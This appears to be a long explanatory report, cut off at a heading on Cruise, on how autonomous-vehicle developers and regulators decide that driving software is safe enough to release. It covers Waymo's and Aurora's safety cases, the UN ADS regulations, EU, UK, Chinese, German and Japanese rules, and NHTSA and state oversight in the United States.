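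There is a statistical argument for Waymo's approach. If each of twelve criteria had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe release, and these errors were independent, 46% of safe releases would fail at least one. Requiring stronger evidence to fail a criterion would reduce these errors but let more unsafe releases through. Judgement lets reviewers ask why a number is bad, but also lets them explain it away when a launch is due. Fixing targets in advance makes that harder inside the company, but Waymo does not publish its targets, so outsiders can't check that it keeps to them. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should agree first on what to measure and then on minimum values.

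The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. It can prohibit driving in dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, or divide the permitted miles unevenly between cities. A mileage cap limits the harm from an unknown risk. If reviewers think a new version might cause as many as one serious crash per million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles would limit the expected number of such crashes to 0.2 at that rate. This approach resembles the staged expansion that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend, but Waymo has not published a formula for setting the cap.

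### How Aurora closes a safety case

Aurora organises its release decision around a public list of claims, the Safety Case Framework. The claims fall under five headings: the truck drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands attacks and misuse, and comes from a trustworthy company. One example Aurora gives is the claim that "safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety."

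Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. A truck with a person behind the wheel needs claims about that person's training and ability to take over, while a driverless truck needs other claims in their place. Aurora's planner combines learned driving with fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights, so engineers can support some claims by checking a rule but must support the rest by testing learned behaviour.

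When the truck passes the test for a requirement, Aurora adds the result as evidence and closes the claim. If the truck fails, engineers can fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the Safety Review Board can accept the risk that remains. A "closed" safety case may therefore include failed tests whose remaining risk Aurora's leaders accepted. Accepting some risk is reasonable in principle, since some always remains, but readers can't tell from the word "closed" how much the leaders accepted.

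The board consists of the heads of departments such as software, hardware and operations, and the chief executive is ultimately accountable. Outsiders have a smaller role. An advisory board of transport-safety experts meets Aurora monthly. In 2024 the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system (its procedures for finding and handling risks) and confirmed that it was effective. Such an audit can show that Aurora reviews risks properly, but not that its trucks crash less often than human drivers.

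Aurora has published simulation results for the 29 fatal crashes it found on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022 in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. The system prevented all 29 in simulation. Even if these were a random sample of such crashes, the result would only show that the system's failure rate is below about 10%. The test also leaves out new kinds of crash that a learned system might cause but a tired or distracted human would not.

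Aurora required a closed safety case before its trucks could drive that route without a person on board. OECD's *Aurora launches commercial driverless trucking service in Texas* (2025) reports that the trucks had covered just over 1,200 driverless miles by launch. By the rule of three, a crash-free record over that distance shows only that they crash less than once every 400 miles, so Aurora based its decision almost entirely on other evidence. Aurora says it sets a level of acceptable performance for each launch, but its report does not include the figure.

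### Approving the next version

Both companies repeat their reviews when the system changes. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. Aurora checks that its safety case is still closed whenever it adds a route, a capability or a new type of truck. It also records the exact version of all software, including sensor firmware, so that engineers know which system each test result describes. Aurora's *Guiding the industry* says the company has closed safety cases for several product releases.

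It is difficult to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Ullrich and colleagues note that fine-tuning a general-purpose model undermines earlier evidence just as retraining does, so a developer can't certify the model once and reuse the certificate for every model derived from it. Waymo combines tests of the new version with whatever road data from older versions it considers "behaviorally relevant". This is sensible because a new version has driven hardly any miles, but someone has to judge which older data are still relevant. The conservative statistical methods described earlier would require a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and neither company publishes such a figure.

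In August 2025, three months after the twelve criteria appeared, Waymo released software that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. The rules-of-the-road criterion covers such violations but sets targets only for "prioritized" behaviours. A test can find the fault only if the car waits beside the bus long enough for the software to determine that the car is in the way. Waymo has not published the review of that release, so outsiders can't tell whether such a test was missing or reviewers accepted its result.

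A gradual rollout gives the company another chance to catch such a fault, though seldom through crashes. Suppose Waymo installed a new version on 5% of its fleet for a week. At its mileage in mid-2026, those cars would drive about 190,000 miles and have 0.13 injury crashes on average. Even if the new version were five times as dangerous, there would be a 53% chance of no injury crashes that week. More common events reveal changes much sooner. If the cars brake hard once every 500 miles (an invented figure), they would do so about 380 times that week, and a 20% rise would be too large to be chance. But a car that drives past a stopped school bus doesn't brake hard, so the company would notice that fault only if it also counted how often its cars passed stopped school buses.

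## What approval authorities ask for outside the United States

Waymo and Aurora decide for themselves when a new version is safe enough to release. Under type approval, a manufacturer also has to convince an authority that the vehicle is safe enough before it can sell it. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules on how to show this for an ADS.

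The forum adopted nearly identical requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU countries, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while the GTR is a template that each country may write into its own law. Only the 1958 agreement requires countries to accept each other's approvals.

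### When the rules take effect

Reports give different dates for when Regulation No. 185 will enter into force. In June, UN News expected this to happen in about a month, while an official told the news agency AFP to expect it in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

On 30 July 2026 the United Nations formally notified member countries of the draft regulation, giving them six months to object. The regulation will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object. No authority can grant an approval under it before then.

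The GTR needed no such waiting period. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the forum establishes a GTR by vote, and each country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

### What a manufacturer has to supply

The two sets of rules ask for the same kinds of evidence.

| Item | What the manufacturer supplies | What the authority does |
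|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Procedures, responsibilities and training, from development to the end of the vehicle's life | Audits them |
| Safety case | A description of the ADS, its safety concept, and claims with arguments and evidence | Reviews it before approval |
| Test environments | Evidence that simulators, tracks and road trials give credible results | Judges whether they are suitable |
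| Test results | Results from simulation, track and public roads | May run its own tests |
| In-service monitoring | Reports on serious events and regular reports on the fleet | Checks whether the safety claims still hold |
| Data recorder | A stored record of what the ADS did | Can retrieve the data |

The safety management system must undergo periodic internal and external audits, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should check that the company's safety policy sets out principles, recognises the risks of automated driving, assigns responsibility and shows commitment. Evidence about how well the vehicle drives has to come from the safety case.

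An independent reviewer must also check the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, complained that the January draft did not specify whether this reviewer had to come from outside the company or what qualifications they needed. It wanted to allow reviewers from a separate part of the same company. The Nimrod case shows that using an outside reviewer does not guarantee an adequate review either.

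The Alliance also objected to the rules on simulation, which in places cover the qualifications of individual staff. It wants authorities to judge the simulator's output instead. But an authority can't repeat millions of simulated runs, so it has to rely partly on who built the simulator and how they checked it.

Under the draft, a country may choose to have its authority run confirmatory tests. A few dozen tests can show whether the manufacturer's results are reliable, though they are too few to establish a low crash rate. If 5% of a manufacturer's reported passes are wrong, an authority that repeats 50 of those tests, chosen at random, has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one error.

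After launch, the manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports and report periodically on wider trends. Under the January draft, an event could be reportable if someone needed medical attention or a vehicle had to be towed. The Alliance argued that these criteria would cover a person who bought a bandage at a pharmacy and a car that couldn't continue driving because a minor impact had damaged a sensor.

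Illegally passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would not meet either threshold. It might still be reportable as a performance issue that creates an unreasonable risk. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes such issues as deviations, degradations or limitations that affect how an ADS drives within its declared ODD. Authorities will have to decide whether a single illegal pass qualifies as one.

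The recorder is meant to help investigators. Recommendations listed by GlobalAutoRegs call for time-stamped records of when the ADS was switched on or off, left its ODD or began a fallback response. Around a collision or similar event, the recorder should also store the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. This may be less than the complete sensor recording engineers would need to reproduce an end-to-end system's behaviour.

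### A standard without a pass mark

The central requirement is that an ADS must be "free from unreasonable safety risks" and perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The rules also set broad requirements for behaviour, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that the GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements and does not require any particular technology.

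In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The same rules have to cover a motorway system that can hand control back to a driver, a city robotaxi and a driverless bus. A fixed set of tests would leave out most of the situations these vehicles meet, and developers could train their software to pass the tests.

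The drawback is that nobody has defined the competent and careful driver. Under the draft guidance, this driver is a general concept, and each manufacturer should explain how it applies the concept, taking account of national differences. Manufacturers may compare the ADS with a reference driver, such as a computer model or a selected group of real drivers. They may also take a behaviour-based approach, for example by listing what a careful driver does near a school and checking that the ADS does the same. The guidance does not rank either approach above the other, and manufacturers may combine them.

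The choice can decide whether a car passes. As the simulation section showed, a car that approaches a school too fast can still outperform a reference driver who starts from the same speed, but it would fail a behavioural rule that requires careful drivers to slow down there.

Manufacturers have just as much freedom in choosing crash statistics, because the guidance calls for "appropriate" selection of such data but leaves the selection to them. In an invented example, human drivers have one injury crash per million km, and people who are drunk, tired, speeding or on the phone drive 10% of the distance but have 40% of the crashes. The remaining drivers have 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67 crashes per million km, so an ADS would need a third fewer injury crashes per km than the overall average to match them. If the manufacturer also excluded newly qualified drivers, the target would be stricter.

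Industry and consumer groups both object to the missing definition, but they want different remedies. The Alliance says that nobody can currently quantify the comparison with a human driver, and it would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers have developed measurable criteria. This would not remove the vagueness, because "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "careful". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, accepts the human comparison as a general concept but wants objective criteria for it. It also wants each safety case to be independently assessed so that they do not become "unreviewed self-attestations".

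Much therefore depends on the authority that grants the approval. In January Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that only receive approvals. Britain replied that the paragraph applied only to the granting authority. Once one country accepts a manufacturer's idea of a careful driver, the other countries that apply the regulation have to accept the approval. This gives manufacturers a reason to apply in the country with the most lenient interpretation.

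Shared guidance could narrow these differences, though it will not create new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. In October 2026, officials and industry also began a series of workshops to compare how countries apply the rules.

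### The driver that could be calculated

An earlier rule, UN Regulation No. 157, did define its careful driver in numbers. Adopted in 2020, it covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. While the system is active, the person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when asked. The system's speed limit was originally 60 km/h. Later amendments raised it to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

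Its guidance includes a model of a competent and careful driver, based largely on Japanese research. For a car that cuts in from the next lane, the model uses these values:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The driver can first notice the cut-in | When the other car is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane |
| Time to recognise the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Further delay before braking | 0.75 seconds |
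| Time for the brakes to reach full force | 0.6 seconds |
| Full braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) |

Suppose that the other car is 20 km/h slower and keeps a steady speed. To avoid a collision, the model driver needs a gap of

6.4 m (before braking) + 2.9 m (while the brakes build up) + 0.7 m (at full braking) = 10 metres

at the moment when the cut-in becomes noticeable. If the gap is 12 metres, the model driver avoids the crash, so the automated car is expected to avoid it too. If the gap is 8 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 18 km/h, and the crash counts as unpreventable. The automated car must still try to reduce the impact.

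Two laboratories that use this model will reach the same verdict, which Regulation No. 185 can't guarantee. But a computer can outperform the model fairly easily. An ADS with the same brakes that starts braking half a second after the cut-in becomes noticeable needs a gap of only 6.4 metres.

The model driver also doesn't react until the other car has begun to move over, whereas a person might see brake lights in the next lane and slow down before that. The EU's Joint Research Centre developed a second model, later included in the regulation, that reacts earlier and more gently as a situation becomes riskier.

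Both models cover three conflicts between vehicles: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car braking ahead. This was workable because Regulation No. 157 applies to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a barrier separates opposing traffic. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a careful driver passes a playground, which helps explain why Regulation No. 185 did not extend the method to every road.

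### Learned software and the next amendments

Regulation No. 185 applies equally to learned and hand-written software. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed to a UN group on AI in vehicles in October 2026 that manufacturers should have an AI management system in addition to those for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, testing, model changes and monitoring on the road. The proposal regulates how a company develops AI and sets no technical requirements for the AI itself. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to write AI tests for each product or re-approve updated models.

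The Dutch approach would let improvements reach the road sooner than re-approving every retrained network. But a company with a procedure for checking updates can still release a bad one, as Waymo did with the school-bus fault. The proposal would be stronger if the authority could also require the manufacturer to retest specific behaviours, such as stopping for school buses, after each update and report the results.

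The same UN group is drafting a reference document on managing the risks of AI. An agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes treating data as a safety-relevant engineering product, drawing confidence from several sources of evidence, and making assurance arguments. These ideas closely resemble those in ISO/PAS 8800. Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems, described above, is at an even earlier stage.

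Britain has raised the possibility of approving an ADS as a separate unit, which a supplier could then sell to several carmakers. Authorities would not have to repeat the whole assessment for every model of car. But a driving network trained on images from cameras on a low saloon may perform differently with cameras on a tall van, so the supplier would still need evidence from each vehicle. The British paper also warns that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

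In another paper, Britain pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no specific provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. An authority may therefore have to decide for itself how to check some of the rules.

The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

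### What the European Union already requires

Manufacturers can already apply for approval to sell a fully automated vehicle in the European Union under Regulation 2022/1426. The regulation requires much the same evidence as the UN rules, apart from its note on 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The manufacturer must show how the ADS handles normal traffic, emergencies, failures and the limits of its ODD, and how it brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The authority then assesses the safety concept, audits the safety management system, checks the simulator and tests the vehicle.

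The regulation is in some places more specific than the UN rules. It lists traffic scenarios for testing and gives parameters for some of them, such as how much distance the vehicle must leave when it turns across traffic. The Joint Research Centre's guidance also describes "acceptable means of compliance". Ciuffo and colleagues explain that manufacturers who follow these methods can expect authorities to presume compliance, although other methods are allowed.

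The European Transport Safety Council objected to the draft regulation because it let manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. It wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers to show that they meet it. The final regulation still lets manufacturers choose their criteria, subject to the authority's assessment. Criteria can therefore be tailored to each service, but two robotaxi companies in the same city can have different safety limits.

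Fully automated vehicles have reached the market under the regulation through a small-series scheme, which exempts them from some ordinary vehicle rules but allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The cap exists because of those exemptions, but it also limits the harm that an unsafe design can do. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 5,000 hours a year and caused deaths at ten times the indicative European rate, they would cause seven or eight deaths in the first year, compared with 50 for a fleet of 10,000.

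The cap also slows the collection of evidence. A company that added 1,500 such vehicles at the start of each year would take about two years and four months to accumulate the 30 million hours without a death needed to demonstrate the 10⁻⁷ rate.

In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. The Commission said the technology was ready for mass production and that UN rules on steering and braking now accommodated it. The cap still applies to robotaxis, shuttles and trucks.

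In exchange, the Commission added specific requirements for parking. The car may not exceed 30 km/h. It must detect test objects placed around it before it sets off, as well as objects behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, whereas elsewhere in the regulation the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria.

The main test object has a weakness, however, because the manufacturer specifies its size. The amendment defines this "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system can't detect a crawling toddler, its manufacturer could specify a taller child, and the car might then pass every test that uses this object. The car must still avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so an alert authority could reject the choice or order a further test. Prescribing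 a crawling toddler as the test object would have been simpler.

The amendment also affects companies that buy their driving software. The manufacturer must make arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, making or operating the ADS, so that its safety management system covers those organisations too. If a carmaker buys a trained network, its system must therefore cover how the supplier developed it.

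### Britain, China, Germany and Japan

In Britain, the law sets the reference driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide decisions on whether to authorise a vehicle. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain become safer because of these vehicles.

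The UK government has said that the careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver. Matching a careful driver and making the roads safer are separate tests, because a robotaxi could match a careful driver on every kilometre and still make the roads more dangerous if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. The government called for evidence on its Statement of Safety Principles in the summer of 2025 and has been aiming to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027.

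China is turning the UN template into a mandatory national standard that manufacturers will have to meet to sell an ADS there. China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national text was based on the draft GTR but added provisions and more detail. This could give Chinese authorities more definite tests than the GTR. It could also mean that a safety case accepted in Europe would need more work for China, which has not joined the 1958 agreement and doesn't have to recognise European approvals.

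Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021, before the EU regulation existed. Under this law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and an authority in the German state concerned separately approves the area of operation. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch off the ADS remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes when it gets stuck.

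German law also requires the ADS to give the protection of human life the highest priority when it can't avoid a crash. If it can't avoid endangering someone, it may not choose between people by age, sex or other personal characteristics. An engineer can check that a hand-written planner doesn't use such characteristics. With an end-to-end system, the engineer would have to change one person's appearance in otherwise identical simulated scenes and see whether the car drives differently.

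Japan's transport ministry stated in its 2018 guidelines that it aims for automated vehicles not to cause injuries or deaths in accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. One test, based on the driver model in Regulation No. 157, is to count a crash as preventable if the model driver would have avoided it. Deciding what is foreseeable is harder, because someone has to list the scenarios.

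Since April 2023, Japan has also allowed services with no driver on board. As in Germany, the operator needs two permissions. The transport ministry approves the vehicle for stated conditions, and the prefecture's public safety commission permits the service.

### Approvals granted so far

Authorities have already approved several automated systems, mostly for slow or simple driving.

| Year | System | Authority | Main limits |
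|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan's transport ministry | Congested motorways, a driver ready to take over |
| 2021 | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot | KBA, under Regulation No. 157 | Motorways at up to 60 km/h, later 95 km/h, a driver ready to take over |
| 2022 | Valet parking by Mercedes-Benz and Bosch | KBA | One car park at Stuttgart Airport |
| 2023 | Driverless carts in Eiheiji | Japan's transport ministry and the local commission | A fixed route of about 2 km at up to 12 km/h |
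| 2025 | Cars by Changan and Arcfox | China's industry ministry | Selected roads at up to 50 and 80 km/h respectively, a driver ready to take over |

The authorities have published little of the evidence behind these decisions, though Honda has said that it simulated about 10 million situations and drove about 1.3 million km on motorways. By the rule of three, even driving that distance without a death would show only that the death rate was below 2.3 per million km, a limit hundreds of times the rate for human drivers. The approval therefore had to rest mainly on the simulations, the design of the system and the driver's ability to take over.

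The Eiheiji carts had no driver to take over, but their ODD made the safety argument much easier. They followed a guide wire in the road. At 12 km/h, a cart that reacts in half a second and brakes gently at 3 m/s² stops in about 3.5 metres.

Even so, in October 2023 one of the carts ran into a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, and no part of the cart had broken. Investigators found that its detection software had not learned to recognise a riderless bicycle from that angle. The operator suspended the service and resumed it in March 2024, after engineers improved the software.

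## What American regulators ask for

An American company can start a driverless taxi service without any federal authority judging how well its cars drive, whereas the operator of the Eiheiji carts in Japan needed two permissions before it could run them with no driver on board. U.S. federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not driving. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply.

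This is partly because the law limits what a standard may contain. A standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use "objective terms". NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) adds that the test procedures must also be objective and must let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle passes. A federal appeals court defined "objective" in 1972, when Chrysler challenged an early airbag rule. The court said that repeating a test under identical conditions must give identical results, and that the outcome must be based on instrument readings rather than opinions. It sent part of the rule back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough.

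If a loosely specified test dummy is too subjective, a "competent and careful human driver" very probably is too. The United States voted for the UN rules that use this phrase but is not bound by them.

The brake standard sets an objective requirement for stopping distance but does not cover when a car should brake. A car must be able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, which anyone with a test track can check. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will drive. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the agency noted that the standard does not address whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". A robotaxi could therefore meet the standard even if it never braked for pedestrians.

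### Finding faults after launch

NHTSA acknowledges that its standards cover a "relatively small part" of a vehicle. Everything else is subject to a general rule that vehicles may not present an unreasonable risk to safety. If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can investigate, demand documents and order a recall, although manufacturers usually start a recall before NHTSA orders one. For an ADS, a recall is often a software update.

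NHTSA judges driving ability in these investigations. In May 2026, it opened one into Avride, a robotaxi developer, after crashes in Texas. Covington quotes NHTSA's concern about the "competence" of Avride's ADS in changing lanes, responding to vehicles entering its lane and avoiding objects that partly block its path. An approval authority might have asked about the same three skills before launch.

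The Avride case began partly with crash reports that the company had to file. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to tell NHTSA about crashes involving an ADS or certain driver-assistance systems. Before that, the agency often learned of such crashes from the news. NHTSA streamlined the order in April 2025. Several companies no longer have to report the same crash, and a company need not file a report for a month in which it had no crashes. The agency also stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up.

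From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. The reports help reveal patterns, as with Avride, but companies don't have to supply the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The order also doesn't cover dangerous driving that doesn't result in a crash, such as Waymo's illegal passes of stopped school buses.

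NHTSA can act on that kind of behaviour in other ways. On 8 July 2026 it wrote to all developers of driverless systems about cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and smoke. It called this a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) points out that the letter names no company and sets no performance standard. Even so, Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026).

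### The exemption test

Federal law does require a safety comparison before sale if a vehicle fails to meet an existing standard and its manufacturer wants an exemption. The manufacturer can apply on grounds of economic hardship, the development of new safety features, or the development of low-emission vehicles. It can also apply if complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle with an "overall safety level at least equal" to that of vehicles without an exemption. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

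Zoox needed an exemption because its robotaxi has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. The company had originally certified that the vehicle met every federal standard, and before the exemption it ran the vehicles on public roads on that basis. NHTSA questioned the certification in 2023, inspected the vehicles and found apparent violations. According to its closing document, NHTSA closed the case after granting Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides in August 2025, on condition that the company remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied.

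Later that month, Zoox applied for permission to run a commercial service. NHTSA's notice inviting public comment, *Zoox* (2026), describes an application covering the vehicle's design, the capabilities of the ADS, and operating procedures, with nine appendices supporting the safety argument. NHTSA then asked for more information on all three subjects. The public files include an owner's manual, an airbag label and training material for emergency crews. Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its submission confidential, so outsiders can read only redacted versions.

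NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards on the fourth ground. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles each year but may not sell any to the public. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle".

That comparison is about equipment. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes a passage from the decision in which NHTSA notes that no performance requirements exist for an ADS that replaces a human driver. NHTSA adds that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. It can ask whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a pedal. On this reading, two robotaxis with identical brakes have the same "overall safety level" even if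 one fails to notice one pedestrian in a thousand and the other misses one in a million.

The reading has some logic, though it seems odd because most people would count hitting pedestrians as part of a vehicle's overall safety. A company can install the same driving software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals and sell it without any safety comparison. If NHTSA required better driving only from Zoox, it would penalise the company for leaving out a pedal that nobody would use.

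### Permission that can change

NHTSA has more control over how Zoox uses the vehicles, because the law lets the agency attach whatever terms it considers appropriate. NHTSA used to attach terms rarely and fix them for the life of the vehicle. It issued Zoox an operational authorisation, a separate set of conditions that NHTSA can change by public letter. Zoox can ask for wider permission as the ADS improves, and NHTSA can tighten the conditions if problems appear without repeating the whole exemption process.

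Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the first set of conditions. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, and its vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. The company must disclose major software and hardware releases, report crashes with video, and send monthly figures on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA may modify, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and Zoox must be able to stop the entire fleet if the agency identifies an imminent danger.

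The monthly figures resemble the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 calls for, except that a regulator also receives them. They are more useful than crash reports for judging a small fleet, because a rise in lane departures could show up within weeks. Zoox's 105 vehicles would need decades without a death to demonstrate the European rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Even if Zoox added the full 2,500 vehicles at the start of each year, and each ran for 5,000 hours a year, demonstrating that rate would take about 20 of the exemption's 24 months.

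In its interim guidance for future applicants, opened for comment in July 2026, NHTSA asks for more about the driving itself. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), applicants should describe the ODD, earlier testing, the perception system and the fallback strategy, and supply their "safety case and overall safety management system". The guidance helps NHTSA choose sensible operating conditions but sets no threshold for the safety case. Given the agency's view of its own authority, a weak argument about driving might lead to tighter conditions rather than a refusal.

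Sidley notes that most robotaxis and driverless trucks need no exemption because they have ordinary controls and meet the existing standards. Federal regulators therefore oversee vehicles without a steering wheel most closely, even if their software drives better than the software in vehicles that have one.

### Federal standards and bills

NHTSA is trying to write the missing standard, and in March 2026 it announced the start of rulemaking on ADS performance. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million project called A2SCEND, in which a consortium run by an arm of the engineering society SAE will gather data for the rulemaking. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029.

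The requirement for objective tests will lead NHTSA toward tests that are easy to repeat and judge, such as one in which a school bus extends its stop arm and the car must stay still for two minutes. Such tests could set a useful minimum, but they would have the weaknesses that led the UN drafters to avoid a fixed list of tests. NHTSA could make it harder to train software specifically to pass the tests by varying speeds and positions at random within published ranges, although manufacturers would then be less certain in advance that their vehicles comply.

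NHTSA is also updating its voluntary safety guidance for the first time since 2017 and has set up a docket for public comments. The announcement lists emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash as example topics for the guidance. It does not mention safety cases, although the components of a safety case were one of nine topics at an NHTSA workshop in November 2025.

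AV STEP, a voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025, would have given safety cases a larger role. Independent assessors would have reviewed participants' safety cases and safety management systems. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. According to Covington, companies' comments suggested that few would join, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill that a House committee approved in May 2026, would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks. According to Baker Donelson's summary, the manufacturer would have to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. It would also have to describe the ODD, the tests, the safety management system and how the ADS detects vulnerable road users. The bill would thus apply the comparison with a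 human-driven vehicle to driving, whereas NHTSA applies it only to equipment when it considers an exemption. But the summary mentions no numerical limit, so manufacturers and regulators would still have to choose a benchmark.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for other automated vehicles, including robotaxis. A draft from early 2026 also called for manufacturers to prepare safety cases. After the Zoox decision, Baker Donelson wrote that the efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. The transport bill was still in dispute in mid-November, when petitioners were urging Democrats to abandon it, according to Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026).

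### What the states require

States license human drivers, and some have extended that role to automated ones. California has the most elaborate system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. To deploy, a company must define its ODD and certify that the ADS can obey traffic law there and will not operate elsewhere. It must also summarise its testing, show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicles. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

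The DMV relies heavily on the company's own certification and has no set road test like the one for learner drivers. In April 2025 it proposed revised rules that would require a safety case and at least 50,000 miles of testing for cars at each stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate of police-reported crashes in the insurance institute's study, so the safety case would have to supply most of the evidence.

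A California law that took effect in July 2026 also lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV. The state can now collect evidence of illegal driving that causes no crash.

Other states ask for less. Arizona mainly requires written statements that the vehicle can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the ADS fails, along with a plan for police. Texas has required a similar authorisation since May 2026, and its motor vehicle department can suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public. In June 2025 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2025) let Zoox give free rides in the Las Vegas area with at most 65 vehicles, within a stated ODD. Lawmakers in Washington, D.C., delayed a vote on allowing driverless services in November 2026 amid concerns about jobs and safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions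 About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

The transport department wants to end this patchwork. In a July 2026 letter to Congress that Fischer quotes, transport secretary Sean Duffy asked for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. He also wanted to lift the caps on deployment and make safety management systems mandatory. If Congress overrode the state permits before NHTSA had a performance standard, a robotaxi might not need permission from any government to drive.

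### How Cruise lost its permits

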